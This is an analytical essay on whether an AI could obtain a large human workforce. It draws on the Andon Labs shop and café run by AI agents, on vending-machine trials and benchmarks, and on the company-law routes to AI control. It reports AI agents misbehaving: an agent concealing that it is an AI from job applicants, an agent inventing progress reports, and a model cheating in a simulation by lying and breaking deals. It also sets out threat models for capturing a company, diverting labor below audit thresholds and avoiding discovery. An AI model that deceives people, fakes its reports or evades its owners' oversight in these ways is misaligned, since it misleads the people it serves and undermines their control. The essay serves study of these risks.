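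Company staff also take paid leave and sometimes have nothing to do. If 15% of paid hours produce no work, the company needs about 1,176 employees to get 2 million hours of work. Wages and payroll tax then come to roughly $63 million before rent and equipment, compared with $59 million for the gigs. The company may therefore be more expensive for simple, separate errands.

Training reverses the result, because paying every new gig worker $25 an hour for ten hours of training would add $250 million, while the company would pay about $250,000, or somewhat more as staff left and were replaced. The premise that companies yield far more labor than gigs is therefore strong for skilled work, teamwork and work that needs shared equipment. For errands that anyone with a phone can do, the premise depends mainly on the buyer's need for secrecy.

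### How fast employers have hired

Some large employers have hired far more than 1,000 people in a very short time. According to its annual reports, Amazon grew from about 798,000 employees at the end of 2019 to about 1,298,000 at the end of 2020, not counting contractors and temporary staff. That is a net gain of about 1,370 people a day. Amazon must have hired more than that, because some employees left during the year.

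Temporary jobs can fill even faster. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that in May 2010 the government hired 411,000 temporary workers for the national census. McDonald's said that it and its franchisees hired 62,000 people in the United States through a hiring day on April 19, 2011.

These cases are an upper limit on hiring speed, and a new company would be much slower. Amazon already had recruiters, warehouses and a well-known name when its orders surged during the pandemic. Its workforce grew by 63% in 2020. At that rate, a company with 50 employees would take about six years to reach 1,000, though small companies can grow faster in percentage terms. McDonald's spread its hires over about 14,000 restaurants, so each needed only four or five people. The census is the closest example of a large workforce assembled almost from nothing, but the government had years to plan it and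 the jobs were short and simple. It was also publicly funded and did not need to sell anything.

### Who pays for the labor

A company with 1,000 full-time staff at $25 an hour pays almost $1 million a week in wages. Unless someone funds the company, that money has to come from customers, who expect work in return. Most of its labor must therefore go to those customers, which is the main limit on what an AI could gain by running such a company.

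Profit margins roughly indicate how much labor a company can spare. Suppose a cleaning company has 1,000 worker-years of labor, spends $36 on each hour of staff time, including overheads, and charges customers $40. If it sold every hour, its margin would be 10%. It can cover its costs by selling only 90% of its hours, which leaves 100 worker-years for something else. In any business whose costs are nearly all labor, the share of hours it can spare equals the margin it would earn by selling them all. A shop can spare somewhat more than its margin, because it doesn't need to buy stock for sales it doesn't make.

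At a 10% margin, an AI would need a company of 10,000 people to get 1,000 spare worker-years without outside money. The company could be smaller if its margin were higher, and an AI that did the accounting, sales and planning itself might have lower costs than its competitors. But competitors could adopt similar systems and cut their prices, and much of the saving would then go to customers.

The constraint is weaker if the work that customers pay for also serves the AI, as in Tegmark's fictional computing centers. Outside funding also weakens it. Drug developers can spend investors' money for years before they sell anything, so a laboratory with a large payroll and no product would not necessarily look strange. An AI could also pay wages from money it earned online, but employing 1,000 people would require more than $50 million a year.

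Gig hiring on the same budget would bring in no revenue, so the AI would have to find the full $59 million elsewhere. The cleaning company's 100 spare worker-years, by contrast, cost the AI only the profit it gives up. The section "How much of an openly employed workforce could serve a hidden purpose?" discusses whether the staff would actually spend those hours on a hidden purpose.

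## Can today's AI systems run a business with human staff?

To take the company route, an AI must be able to hire suitable people, schedule their shifts, deal with absences and earn enough to pay them. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023, tests whether current AI agents can do this in real businesses. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each run by a different agent. Petersson's motive is close to the idea of a labor limit. He predicts in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* that AIs will create a lot of economic value but "will be bottlenecked by physical labour".

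### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave an agent named Luna $100,000, internet access and a corporate credit card, and told it to open a store and make a profit, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The store, Andon Market, sells books, candles, prints, games and its own merchandise.

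Luna has run on more than one of Anthropic's Claude models, so the shop's record is not a test of any single model. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Andon Labs says Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended the dismissal described below. In July it was running on Claude Fable 5.

Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural, and arranged trash collection and an alarm system. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and phone. A second system compares Luna's behavior with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule.

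Luna advertised jobs on Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It offered some applicants a job after one call. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had hired three people before the dismissal, including a part-timer who had been there from the start.

Applicants did not always learn that they were talking to an AI. When one remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. But Luna left this out of the job listing, explaining that disclosure would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". It withheld the information to make hiring easier, not to protect a secret purpose. The listing drew enough candidates to staff the shop.

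Luna made many mistakes that a new human manager would be unlikely to make. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it didn't need on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the storefront. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (Barmann, 2026) also reported lower pay for female staff, although the workforce was too small to show whether the difference was a pattern.

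The most informative failure involved two customers from outside Andon Labs. John Torous and Jill Noorily, of the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess, visited in June to buy two mugs. Customers order by picking up a blue telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't sell them the mugs without her because nobody had given the employee permission to take cash or cards. Torous and Noorily then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, during which payment links failed and some messages went unanswered. The mugs eventually arrived broken.

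### Sales and losses

Two weeks after the shop opened, Luna was telling visitors that it would be profitable within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought that unlikely. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the same period, Luna reported growing revenue, consignment deals with local artists and a new book club. Luna also acknowledged that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI, and that such curiosity would not sustain a three-year lease. By mid-September the shop had made sales but no profit.

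NDTV, citing figures from Time, reports that the shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, a drop of about $39,000. The real loss could be smaller, because unsold stock is still worth something, or larger, because Andon Labs may be paying some of the shop's costs from other funds. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and at $25 an hour, two full-time employees and one half-time employee would earn about $52,000 over the same period. If the shop's account paid for both, sales must have exceeded the cost of the goods by more than $50,000.

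Most new shops lose money at first, so a loss after five months is weak evidence that an AI can't run one. But few get as much free publicity as this one. Barmann's later article, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, says the store has no clear purpose except as a marketing tool for Andon Labs. If so, its owner has reasons other than sales to keep it open.

### The dismissal

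On August 14, 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee. As far as the company knew, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. TechFeed, a Japanese site, gives a detailed account in its summary of an article from The Decoder.

Six days before hiring the employee, Luna wrote a staff handbook. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna logged only six of them as late. On one shift, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. The employee also bought personal snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

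If the lateness was spread evenly, the employee was late for the third time on about the fourth shift, and Luna's own rule required a warning at that point. Instead, the problem continued for weeks or months, depending on the account, until Andon Labs staff told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was a good fit.

Luna found the handbook but at first proposed only a warning. Staff pointed out that there had already been several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna went through the whole record and recommended dismissal, citing lateness, misuse of the card, ignored instructions and general unreliability. As an alternative, it offered a final written warning followed by a two-week improvement plan. It advised telling the employee about the dismissal in a conversation. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation, accepted it and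 told the employee.

Accounts differ on how much the staff steered the result. LobsterBlog, a skeptical newsletter, argues that Luna fired the worker only after a manager made clear that this was the desired outcome. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* describes a milder prompt to think harder about whether the worker suited the job. They also differ on whether Luna had already been addressing the lateness. The Next Web says Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) says Luna routinely forgave the lateness.

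On any of these accounts, Luna could make a sensible case for dismissal when asked, but did not notice on its own that there was one. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

### Seven models on the same case

Andon Labs replayed the case three times with each of seven leading AI models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, never recommended it. Andon Labs also tested GPT-4o, an older model that users had often criticized for agreeing with them too readily, after someone on X predicted that it would not fire anyone. It chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

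Three runs per model is a small sample. A model that recommended dismissal 80% of the time would have about a 51% chance of doing so in all three runs (0.8^3). The replays also mostly tested the easier part of the task, which was deciding what to do about an employee whose record somebody had already questioned. At the shop, nobody examined the case until people intervened.

Hiring went worse. When Luna looked for a replacement, one applicant had several warning signs, including frequent job changes, which Luna took as evidence of broad experience. Andon Labs replayed this decision 21 times across the models, and they recommended hiring the applicant every time. When reminded of what the previous employee had done, the models asked to check references first in 18 of the 21 runs.

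Luna couldn't reach any of the applicant's references. It gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and recommended hiring again, as did the models in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs then required at least one confirmed reference, and the applicant did not get the job. Stronger models were more willing to fire a bad employee, but no model was reliably cautious about hiring one.

The two agents were just as lenient about leave and lateness. Across the shop and the café, they approved all 26 requests for leave and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. In July an employee told Luna they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue". Luna also approved a seven-day working week that might have broken California labor law. Andon Labs, as the legal employer, would have been responsible for any violation.

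Staff may like such a manager. The part-timer told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried about the shop's failure to make money. Such light supervision would be a serious weakness in an AI trying to obtain labor, since the AI would be paying for hours that people did not work.

### The café in Stockholm

The café's manager is Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. People found the premises and gave Mona the lease and starting capital. Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the operational details itself and ask for any new tools it needed. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, the agent then arranged electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating.

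Mona also recruited the baristas. It advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Fortune (2026) reports that the café passed a Swedish labor inspection. However, Sprudge, a coffee news site, reports that Mona often messaged staff outside working hours, which Swedish employers are expected to avoid.

Mona handled purchasing badly. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to an Andon Labs post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. It sometimes missed the bakery's ordering deadline, so the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu.

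The café had made more than $5,700 in sales by early May, but less than $5,000 of its original budget remained. Much of the money spent may have gone to one-off opening costs, so a few weeks of sales are weak evidence of whether the café could eventually cover its costs.

### Vending machines and a company of agents

Andon Labs started with vending machines. By August 2025 it had installed seven in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). AI agents decided what to stock, how much to charge and which suppliers to use. If an agent asked for help with ordering or restocking, Andon Labs charged it a fee. The agents were buying human labor, but only from the company that had set them up.

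The best-known of these trials was Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs gave a Claude agent named Claudius a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic switched to a newer model with better tools for tracking customers and inventory, and expanded the project to San Francisco, New York and London. Revenue rose, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors.

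A similar trial at the Wall Street Journal also failed. Futurism reports that the agent running a kiosk in the newspaper's offices started with $1,000 and ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A second agent acting as chief executive did not prevent the losses.

In 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff founded a startup, HurumoAI, and staffed it almost entirely with AI agents, including its chief executive and head of technology. He wrote in WIRED that the head of technology phoned him to report on user testing that had never happened. The agents mostly did nothing unless he prompted them, but when he joked about a company retreat, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up the computing credits he had bought. They did produce a working prototype of a web application, with human technical help and strict limits on their meetings.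 HurumoAI shows little about managing people, but its agents, like Luna, had trouble starting necessary work. An employer also can't tell what its workforce is doing if its managers invent progress.

All of these businesses dealt with real customers or suppliers, but Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs also designed, is a simulated test. In its second version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, handling stock, prices, daily fees and difficult suppliers. The score is an average over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the year.

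Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported the latest results in August. Three models ran competing machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That is less than a fifth of the $63,000 estimate, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the estimate was for a machine without these rivals.

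Claude Opus 5 got the top score in the simulation partly by cheating. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, it broke 11 agreements with its competitors, lied to suppliers about better offers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The models apparently knew that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently in a real business. In the real shop, another Claude model told a late employee not to stress. The simulated vending machine has no staff, so scores can show whether a model keeps track of its stock over a long period, but they are little help in predicting how it would treat employees.

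### What people supplied

Andon Labs says its mission is to build "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. So far, people have done or paid for much of what its two businesses needed.

| What the business needed | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Chose the shop's design and stock | Found the café's premises and signed the shop's lease |
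| Money | Decided how to spend it | Provided the capital and covered the losses |
| A legal employer | Advertised, interviewed and chose staff | Employed the shop's staff through Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay |
| Permits and contracts | Obtained the café's permits and utilities | Provided a registered company, Vectorview AB, to operate the café |
| Discipline | Wrote the rules and recommended a dismissal | Prompted the review, approved the decision and told the employee |
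| Rescue | Asked for help or new tools | Monitored the agents and corrected mistakes |

An AI acting alone would have to replace every item in the right-hand column. Some are easy to buy, since a law firm can register a company and a payroll provider can handle wages and tax. Money is harder to get, because neither business has shown that it can support itself. The law on who may control a company is a separate obstacle (see "Could an AI gain control of a company?").

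Rescue is the hardest to replace, because Andon Labs was looking for mistakes and knew what Luna was supposed to be doing. An AI with a hidden purpose could not ask for the same help without revealing part of that purpose. However, it could hire an experienced shop manager, who would notice late staff and missing bread orders without knowing who owned the business or why. Andon Labs left out human managers to test its agents, but an AI that wanted labor would have no reason to do so.

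### How much better models would help

Several of the failures look fixable. Luna forgot its attendance policy, but ordinary scheduling software can count late arrivals and send a warning after the third. Such software, or a more reliable memory, would prevent many of the mistakes that Andon Labs attributes to information dropping out of Luna's working context. Project Vend similarly improved when its agent got a newer model and better tools.

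Poor judgment may last longer. Luna approved the weak applicant without any lapse of memory, and all seven models made the same choice at first. In Project Vend, the trouble with contracts and impostors also continued after the upgrade, and an AI employer would deal with both constantly. But leniency toward staff may partly result from developers training chatbots to be agreeable, which developers can change. Petersson says developers are already training models to be "more ruthless" in pursuing goals, and he warns that people may not want to live under bosses like that.

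Even a well-run shop would be weak evidence about a large employer. Andon Market uses the labor of about two and a half full-time workers, so it would take 400 such shops to reach 1,000 worker-years a year. At the same rent, their leases would cost $36 million a year. The need for human help might grow more slowly than the number of shops. If each shop took two hours of human attention a week, 20 full-time supervisors could look after all 400. The two-hour figure is invented, and Andon Labs has probably spent far more time than that on its one shop.

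A single company with 1,000 employees would also raise problems that a three-person shop never faces, such as coordinating departments, settling disputes between them and keeping skilled people from leaving for competitors. No experiment described here has tested an AI on any of these. But the small-shop experiments do test some skills that a large employer needs, including recruitment, scheduling and discipline. Current agents can already recruit quickly, though not carefully.

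The recruitment result matters more for the labor limit than the shop's losses do. An AI agent with a budget and a company behind it found three people willing to work regular shifts under its direction, though they could have worked for someone else. They supplied more than half as much labor as the low estimate for all of RentAHuman in February. Their work was minding a gift shop, and on at least one day in June they could not sell anything without Luna.

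## Could an AI gain control of a company?

A company can sign a lease, open a bank account and employ people. An AI cannot do these things in its own name, but it could do them through a company whose decisions it made. It could gain this control in three ways. Someone could found a company for the AI and then leave it in charge. A person could own and direct a company on paper while acting for the AI. Or the managers of an existing company could come to follow the AI's decisions.

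| Path | Who must sign | Who must agree | Who must fail to notice or object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company founded for the AI | A human founder | The founder, who gives up control | Officials and courts that expect a human in charge |
| Company held by a person acting for the AI | That person, as owner or director | That person, who may or may not know that the client is an AI | Banks, officials and staff, if the arrangement is secret |
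| Existing company | Nobody new | Managers who let the software decide | Owners, directors and auditors, once the AI's aims differ from theirs |

### Who may be a director or owner

No legal system has yet made an AI a legal person, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). A company is responsible for its software much as it is for its other tools. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which the paper cites, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

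Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires company directors to be human. British law requires every company to have at least one human director. Companies can own other companies, but the chain of ownership normally ends with a person, called the beneficial owner.

These rules determine who holds an office, but they still let directors take advice from software. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that electronic agents already make trades and negotiate contracts for people, so an AI doesn't need legal personhood to take part in commerce.

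### A company run by software alone

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already allows a limited liability company (LLC) with no humans in charge. An LLC's owners, called members, set most of its rules by private agreement. Bayern (2019) explains in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that the agreement could commit the company to carrying out a program's decisions, and the human members could then withdraw. The company could still own property, make contracts and go to court. The program could be quite simple. One of Bayern's examples runs vending machines and pays people to install and stock them.

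Bayern's main critic is the lawyer Matthew Scherer, who replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer objects that an LLC stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. New York's statute, for instance, defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". Bayern answers that a definition does not override a statute's working rules, and that some states expressly allow LLCs without members. Virginia lets an LLC start with none and sets no default deadline for finding any. Bayern acknowledges that legislators wrote such provisions for companies that lawyers register in advance and keep until a client needs one. He adds that one favorable state would be enough, because American states generally leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state that chartered it.

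Both men are predicting what courts would do. Bayern has the stronger argument about the law's wording, but a judge faced with a company that has nobody in charge might care more about what the legislators intended.

The most alarmed response to Bayern was *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018). Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, doubted Bayern's reading of the statutes on memberless LLCs but concluded that software could control most kinds of company by other means. To test the rule that directors must be human, he registered a Delaware corporation whose founding document put an LLC in charge instead of a board, and the state granted the charter. LoPucki took this as evidence that founders can opt out of the rule. The evidence is modest, because a court might not uphold a filing that the state accepted, and a human had set up the corporation.

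LoPucki and Bayern also disagree about whether such companies would be dangerous. Bayern thinks they would add little danger, because an AI can already do almost as much with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki replies that a human collaborator has scruples, can go to prison and can't be copied. He also says an AI would want a company rather than a false human identity because someone who deals with a person expects to meet that person again, whereas a company can send different employees each time. Its staff could also open accounts, hold interviews and appear in court.

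An AI could copy its software to guard against a shutdown, but it couldn't copy a trained workforce or a building full of equipment. LoPucki imagines an AI with companies in ten jurisdictions, each of which has a 90% chance of banning them. On average one company would survive, and if the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one survivor would be about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). But if a court closed a company with 1,000 employees, the AI would lose their labor even if another copy of the software still controlled a company abroad.

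Governments can close such companies. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) notes that states create corporations and can dissolve them at their discretion, and Bayern accepts that a state could seek to dissolve a software-run LLC. A company without an owner might also attract people who want to take it. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), Fagan proposes that the first person to gain custody of an untraceable AI should become its owner, with bounties for AIs that wouldn't otherwise be worth taking. His main worry is that a business with no known owner could avoid tax and undercut competitors that pay it.

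An AI with its own goals would also need to find a founder. LoPucki lists reasons someone might launch such a company, including philanthropy, terrorism, curiosity and avoiding liability. In most of these cases, the founder chooses the software's goals before giving up control. The AI would have to persuade or deceive someone into launching a company that served the AI's goals instead. The new company would start with no staff and only the money its founder put in.

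### A company held by a person

The second path is to work through a willing collaborator, as Bayern describes. The arrangement can be honest, as when Andon Labs acts as the legal employer of the staff Luna chose. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes a formal version, in which an AI would direct the operations of a European limited company while human-controlled entities kept the liability.

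Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, go further and propose a new legal form, the "A-corp", which identifiable humans would own and AIs would run. Every official act would need a digital certificate unique to the company. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other AIs. The A-corp would make it ordinary for an AI to run a company, but investigators could use the certificate to trace any contract or payment to the human owners.

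Without such a law, an AI that uses a collaborator has no legal way to control them. The collaborator owns the shares and controls the bank account. If they sell the business or keep the profits, the AI can't sue, because it isn't a legal person. It could offer the collaborator a continuing income or threaten to expose them, but a threat might lead them to go to the police. Investigators could also question the collaborator. The human allies Karnofsky describes, who would rent servers and buy land for the AIs, would pose the same problem, and they would gain more by keeping the property as its value rose.

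### State laws on personhood and company office

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho enacted such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to the same article. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts Tennessee as a fourth state with a law, although The Regulatory Review listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June. According to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban*, Utah's law forbids courts and government bodies to recognize AI as a legal person. The law also applies to land, plants and bodies of water.

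Laws of this kind do little to block the three paths. In Bayern's scheme the legal person is the company, and the software only makes its decisions. On the other two paths, humans hold every office and own every share. The laws do confirm that an AI can't enforce a bargain with a collaborator.

Banning AIs from holding company office would have more effect. Ohio's House Bill 469 would void the appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, or to a similar role. The bill was still in a House committee in early March 2026, according to the Ohio General Assembly's record. A Missouri bill would also bar AI systems from corporate roles and from owning property. Ohio's wording would probably prevent a shop from formally naming an AI as its manager, but it would be much harder to apply to a human manager who kept the title and approved whatever the software recommended.

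### What banks and officials check

Company registers, banks, tax offices and labor inspectors each cover a different part of a business. A register records the company's name, its address and usually its directors. Banks must know who their customers are, and a US rule that took effect in 2018 required them to identify the people who own or control a company that opens an account. An American business that wants a tax number must name a responsible individual, and once it has staff, it reports their wages and the tax it withholds. Labor inspectors check pay, hours and safety, and can visit the workplace and talk to employees.

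Some of these checks are meant to identify the person who controls a company, but none is designed to find out whether that person follows a program's advice. Mona's café in Stockholm passed a labor inspection with an AI openly in charge, because the inspection concerned working conditions.

Field evidence suggests that organizations apply the checks unevenly. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman wrote to thousands of firms that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification. The experiment is old and tested only the firms' first replies, so it is weak evidence about banks or current practice. Workplace inspections are also rare. The US Wage and Hour Division, which enforces federal rules on pay, has fewer than 1,000 investigators for about 165 million workers.

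These gaps matter less than they may seem to, because most officials would find nothing wrong at a company that pays its staff and taxes on time, even if they checked it every month. The checks are more useful against a company that files false papers, since officials can prosecute a false filing without working out what the company is for. A collaborator who has a secret arrangement with an AI would risk prosecution if they lied in a filing about who controls the business.

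### Ownership rules in 2025 and 2026

LoPucki complained in 2018 that American governments could not tell who controlled the companies they chartered. Congress responded to the wider problem of anonymous companies with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. Leddy explains in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* that the act at first required many businesses to report their owners, officers and other controllers to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau.

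The Treasury has since exempted American companies from reporting their owners. The exemption was provisional in March 2025, and U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on August 11, 2026 that it would be permanent. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026) says the rule took effect on August 14. FinCEN will also delete what Americans had already reported, but foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners. The Treasury called the reports a burden on law-abiding businesses and said that ending them would not compromise national security. Investigators can still seek records from banks and tax authorities, but they have lost what would have been a single national list.

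Britain has moved in the opposite direction. Since November 18, 2025, new company directors and people with significant control (the British term for beneficial owners) have had to verify their identity with Companies House, the national register. Anyone who acts as a director without verification commits an offence, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Companies House reform*. Existing directors and controllers have a transition period that ends on November 17, 2026. Knights' *Companies House extends the deadline for compulsory ID checks* estimates that there are more than seven million of them. By the end of June, only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had confirmed a verified identity, according to Geary's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026).

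European Union member states have had to maintain ownership registers since a 2015 directive, according to Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026). The EU's top court ended general public access to them in 2022. A newer directive gave states until July 10, 2025 to open the registers to people with a legitimate interest in fighting money laundering. Journalists, civil society groups and academics who work on the subject are presumed to qualify, according to Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*. States had until July 10, 2026 to adopt further rules on the registers, and the e-Business Register's *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026* reports that Estonia restricted access to its ownership data on that date. The directive's general deadline is July 10, 2027, according to eucrim's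 *New Anti-Money Laundering Directive (AMLD 6)*.

A reliable register would cause the most trouble for a company with no humans in charge, which would have nobody to name as its controller. If a company had a human collaborator, the register would give investigators that person's name. It would make no difference for a captured company, because the people listed would be its real owners.

### Capturing an existing company

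An AI could capture an existing company without a founder, a collaborator or false papers. Fagan notes that company law already encourages owners to delegate control to managers, because managers can respond to events that the rules don't cover. A manager's discretion is worth less where software can compute the best decision, and Fagan expects that owners could eventually delegate even the broad supervision of a business to machines. He adds that no corporation has yet eliminated managerial discretion. Capture doesn't require eliminating it, and Bayern mentions in a footnote that an algorithm can direct some of a company's activities without controlling the whole company.

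A distribution company with 1,000 employees might buy an AI system to plan shifts. At first, a manager would read every schedule. After six months without a serious mistake, the manager might approve them unread, and the company might let the system choose suppliers and shortlist job applicants too. The system might also write the monthly report that the directors see. The AI would then make most decisions about the workforce, although nobody had changed their title or signed anything unusual. Some laws require a human to take part in certain decisions, such as dismissals, but this adds little control if the human approves everything.

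The distribution company's main attraction for an AI is its staff. An AI that captured the company would direct 1,000 people from the start, while a new company could take years to reach that size. Customers would already be paying the staff's wages, and the company would already have premises, a credit record and a tax registration.

However, the AI would have no right to keep its position. Directors can cancel its contract, and shareholders can replace directors who won't. Auditors can refuse to approve the accounts and tell the board why. Unlike a human chief executive, an AI can't own shares, negotiate severance pay or sue for unfair treatment. It might try to withhold passwords or data, but an honest system would have no reason to do that, so the attempt would probably confirm the owners' suspicions.

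The AI could lose its position even if the owners suspected nothing. They might find a cheaper product, sell the company or hire a director who dislikes the software. If the chance of this were 20% a year, a figure invented for illustration, the AI would have about a 51% chance of keeping its position for three years (0.8^3) and a 33% chance of keeping it for five. Luna ran on more than one model within months, and even a routine upgrade could end an AI's control if the new model did not share its aims.

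The power to withdraw an AI's authority is only useful if someone has a reason to use it and the company can operate without the AI. Directors who see good profits may not ask how the software achieved them. If the AI writes the reports, much of their evidence about the AI comes from the AI. After a few years, the planners who used to do the work may have left, and switching the system off could stop deliveries the next morning. Auditors offer limited help because they check whether the accounts are accurate, not whether each shift served the owners' interests. Many small private companies aren't audited.

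Owners do have one strong reason to pay attention, because they pay for the software's mistakes. The Air Canada case suggests that a company can't escape a claim by blaming its AI. But this liability gives owners a reason to look for errors that hurt customers or cost money, and an AI that served customers well might divert some labor without making such errors.

Capture is therefore the most plausible of the three ways for an AI to obtain a large workforce, and probably also the easiest for humans to reverse. The AI keeps its position by running the business well enough that the owners leave it alone, which limits how much of the staff's time it can divert. If it controlled many companies through the same product, losing one client would matter less, but discovery at one company could lead all the others to switch the product off in the same week.

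## How much of an openly employed workforce could serve a hidden purpose?

An employer can't use its staff's working hours for just any purpose. If an AI controlled a distribution company, the company would still have to deliver parcels, and most of its staff would spend most of their time doing that. The claim that directing a workforce means having its labor for any end implies that the diverted share, the part of the workforce's hours that serves the AI, is close to 100%.

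Suppose an AI directs 100,000 full-time employees, about as many as a large manufacturer has.

| Diverted share | Usable worker-years per year | Average per employee | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 2 hours a year | One small department |
| 1% | 1,000 | 20 hours a year | One large site |
| 100% | 100,000 | 2,000 hours a year | The company's ordinary product is what the AI wants |

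Even at 0.1%, the AI would get more labor in four years than the 350 worker-years that seemed to be the most one secret gig operation could supply. A small share of a very large company's workforce is therefore enough for many projects. At a company with 1,000 employees, the same three shares would yield 1, 10 and 1,000 worker-years.

The AI could spread the diverted hours across the whole staff or concentrate them in one department. Taking two hours a year from each of 100,000 employees would hardly disturb their work, but any of them could mention the unexplained task to others. A department of 100 people working full time on the hidden purpose would supply about the same number of hours with far fewer witnesses, though each would see much more.

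### What keeps the share low

Job descriptions and customers set the first limits on how much hidden work employees can do. A forklift driver will probably move an unmarked crate without asking what is in it. But if the company told the driver to spend a month wiring a server room, the driver would ask why, and the trucks would leave late. Customers would complain about the delays whatever the cause. Wages also come from customers' payments, which is why the cleaning company with a 10% margin could spare only a tenth of its hours.

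Budgets make it harder to use even that tenth. At $25 an hour, diverting 1% of the 100,000-person company's labor would cost $50 million a year in wages. Someone has to approve that spending, and department heads who want the money for their own departments have a reason to question it. Auditors may be less of an obstacle. As a rule of thumb, they often treat an error of about 5% of pre-tax profit as large enough to matter. If the company earned $1 billion before tax, that threshold would be $50 million, while diverting 0.1% of its labor would cost only $5 million.

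Some employees also have duties that their employer can't cancel. The American National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members to put public safety first and to notify an appropriate authority if someone overrules them in a way that endangers life or property. An engineer who signs off a building usually has to know what will go inside it. Accountants, doctors and pharmacists can lose their licenses for following an improper order. A minority of staff have these duties, but a project that needs a building permit or a controlled chemical needs one of those people.

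Staff without a license can refuse too. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees, or about 5% of the workforce, signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google then said it would not renew the contract. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had separately refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win other military work. But Google's staff knew what the contract was for, whereas workers serving a hidden purpose wouldn't know they had a reason to refuse.

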